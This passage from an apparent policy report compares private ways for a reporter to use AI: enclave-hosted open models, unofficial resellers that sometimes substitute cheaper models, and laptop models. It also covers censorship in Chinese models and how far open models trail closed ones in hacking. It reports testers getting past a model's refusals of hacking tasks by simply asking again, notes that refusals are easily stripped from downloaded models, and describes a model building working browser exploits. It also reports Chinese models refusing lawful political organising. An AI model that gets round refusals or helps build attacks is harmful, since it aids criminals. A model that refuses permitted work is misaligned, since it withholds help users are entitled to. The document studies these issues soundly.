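*AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #1* (Vachon, 2025) describes Maple's version. Its server code is public, and users get cryptographic proof that the servers run that code. The proof does not show that the code is harmless, so someone independent has to read it, and do so again after each update. The reporter also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machines, since physical access can defeat an enclave. A chat page in a browser is less secure than an installed app, because the company sends the page each time she opens it and could send her a version that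 doesn't check the proof.

Maple lets people who pay in bitcoin open an account without an email address. The price of sealed servers should not be a serious obstacle. Ordinary hosts charge roughly $2 per million words for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so even if sealed servers charged several times as much, processing her documents would cost a few dollars.

### An unofficial reseller

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries the models' makers do not serve. The code behind 187 research papers used at least one of these services. Anonymous individuals run 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have closed.

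The researchers, most of them at CISPA, a German centre for information security, tested three popular services in depth. They asked each one a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Of the 24 models they tested this way, 11 did not match the advertised name. Two services that sold GPT-5 appeared to be supplying GLM-4-9B instead, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. Their customers may have shown their documents to a stranger to use a model they could have run themselves.

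In a trial with known models, fingerprinting wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. A match is not very reassuring either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three services, yet it scored about 84% on a medical exam through Google and 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why, and they do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test.

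Exposure is a greater danger to the reporter than getting the wrong model. A reseller in China can read what she sends and often takes payment through Alipay or WeChat, which record her legal name. The police can also easily pressure a seller who is breaking the law.

### When the danger is a police raid

The Human Rights Foundation ranks proxies as the least private tools, enclaves as more private and local models as the most private. That order makes sense if a reporter fears the AI company, or a government that can make demands of it. It ranks local models too high if she fears a raid, because chat apps normally save conversations on her laptop, where her documents are also stored. An enclave service might leave nothing on the laptop except an app, if she has signed out and the app stores no history.

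The foundation's descriptions also overstate the privacy these services offer. It says that enclave services encrypt chats so that "only the user can read them", but the model has to process the decrypted text, so the chats' privacy depends on the hardware. It also says that one proxy reveals no user information, although the wording of a prompt can identify its author.

| | Model on a laptop | Open model in an enclave | Unofficial reseller |
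|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Well below the best open and closed models | Up to that of the best open models, if the service offers them | Advertised as the best closed models, but may be something else |
| Cost and hardware | Free software; about 32 GB of memory | A paid account; an ordinary phone or laptop | Often below the official price; any device |
| Whom she must trust | The makers of the app and the model file | The chip maker, those who check the code, those who guard the machines | The reseller, and the provider behind it |
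| What an unlocked device shows the police | Saved chats and the model itself | Saved chats, or an open session | Saved chats and payment records |
| What a hostile network sees | The download, then nothing | That she uses the service, when and how much | That she uses the service, when and how much |

Encrypting the disk protects saved chats only if the laptop is switched off when the police arrive and its owner can refuse to give them the password. In some countries, refusing is a crime.

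### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' Progress Index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, had 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

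Other measures give similar results. In May, Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and finds that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks that take less than about eight hours.

Benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, especially when a user keeps bringing them new kinds of problems, as a reporter does.

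The gap also varies greatly by subject. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared what was probably the best open model in June with three closed ones. The table gives percentage scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 |
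| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The small differences at the top of the table mean little, because both models get nearly everything right there, but the differences at the bottom are large. Both sides have since released stronger models, so the scores are better evidence of where closed models lead than of how large the lead is today.

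Laptop-sized models trail both the best models overall and the best open models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models in August 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar lag in April for a model with 27 billion parameters. The best open models are three or four months behind.

### The ministry documents and a question about security

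There seem to be no public tests of how well these models translate leaked documents, and there is little evidence on how they handle the languages of repressive states. The closest evidence is a year old and comes from MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.2%, compared with 87.7% for GPT-5 and 83.8% for Claude Opus 4. The exam includes Arabic and Chinese but not Persian or Russian, and answering exam questions is easier than translating an official memo precisely. The French company Mistral offers open models, some small enough to run offline, that cover more than 40 languages, but they may not translate all of them well.

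The reporter could test the local model herself by having it translate a recent statement that the ministry published in both languages, then comparing the result with the official translation. A statement newer than the model is best, since the model cannot have seen its official translation in training.

A laptop model will probably struggle more with the length of the documents than with any one page. Four hundred pages may not fit in its working memory, so she would have to split them up, and the model could miss a link between a name in one part and a company in another. She can partly get around this by having it list every name and company on each page, then searching the combined list herself. The largest open models can take in several hundred pages at once, which is a good reason to prefer an enclave for this job. In either case, a person who reads the language should check the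 few sentences her story depends on.

A small model can answer common security questions, such as how to encrypt a laptop, but it may present outdated instructions as current. She can check those against a published guide without revealing anything about her story. The lone spyware researcher has a harder task. The open model GLM-5.2 has a clear advantage for him because it refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks. It is a weaker assistant than the models OpenAI reserves for vetted organizations, but he can use it today.

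### Censorship in Chinese models

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Chinese law requires AI services to restrict content that threatens the state. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests about China and 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign country. Four American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign country. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, helped to plan a petition in a Canadian city but not in Chinese ones.

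The Chinese models also refused about half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. They evidently censor organising itself as well as criticism, so an activist who wants help with a campaign is more likely to be refused than a reporter who wants a summary.

Some refusals disappear when the model runs on the user's own computer, because a company that hosts a model can add filters. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Chinese models refused only 18 of 23,736 attempts at financial questions. But three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a liquor company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. According to the study, refusals depend on who hosts a model as well as on the model itself. A leaked memo that quotes Xi could trigger the same kind of filter.

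The rest is in the model itself. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two, but they found a smaller gap in a pair of open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, which refused 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of those about elsewhere. Other developers have removed the refusals from DeepSeek's models, but *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that the altered versions still gave answers that followed the official line. They tested models from ten companies, including some that non-Chinese developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of that line. Their study is qualitative, so it does not show how often this happens.

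Retraining can do more to remove censorship. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the American company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the new model did not inherit the censorship. CTGT tested only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of questions, and few newsrooms could repeat the work.

A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A reporter working on China should therefore ask in English where she can, and compare the answers with those of an American or European model. A translation that softens an order to detain someone is harder to notice than a refusal. American models also have this problem to some extent.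 Fortune (2026) describes research in which several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state media between 3% and nearly 10% of the time.

### Hackers can download the same models

The developer of an open model cannot see what users ask, ban them or take the model back, which makes the model safer for the reporter but also more useful to a criminal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can often easily remove a downloaded model's refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

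Open models are cheap as well. One run of a simulated attack on a company network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI estimated that a run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who rents a server to run such a model may leave a payment record with the server company, but avoids dealing with an AI provider that checks passports.

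Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. But attackers can change tactics within a week, while a hospital may take months to update its systems.

In the earlier break-even test, better alternatives reduce both the harm from a refusal and the benefit of a check. But they do not reduce the harm to people who comply with the check and whose records later leak, so on balance they weaken the case for a check.

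Open models do not benefit legitimate users and criminals equally, however. A gang can afford a server and someone to run it, but many activists cannot. But open models come closest to closed ones in general knowledge and reading, which reporters mostly need, and are furthest behind in the skills that ambitious hackers want.

### Where closed models lead by enough

Verified access protects the most in advanced hacking, where open models still trail closed ones. An attack on AISI's simulated company network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model, kept pace with the closed model Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Closed models can also pull ahead suddenly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview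 was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing attacks, Epoch AI estimates. AISI does not predict whether open models will match that jump as quickly.

Biology is harder to judge. GLM-5.2 nearly matches the closed models on science questions, and CAISI found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. This suggests that requiring verified access would withhold little basic knowledge. But CAISI did not measure whether the answers were accurate, and even a small lead could matter if it helped someone finish a weapon.

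An identity check achieves much less for translation, ordinary programming and report writing. The consultant's surveillance system in Mali kept running on a different model after Anthropic banned him, and a police unit that needs daily briefings can download one too. Providers should also review the list of checked capabilities regularly and stop asking for a passport once a free model can do the same thing. Otherwise they will keep collecting dissidents' names while hackers use the free model.
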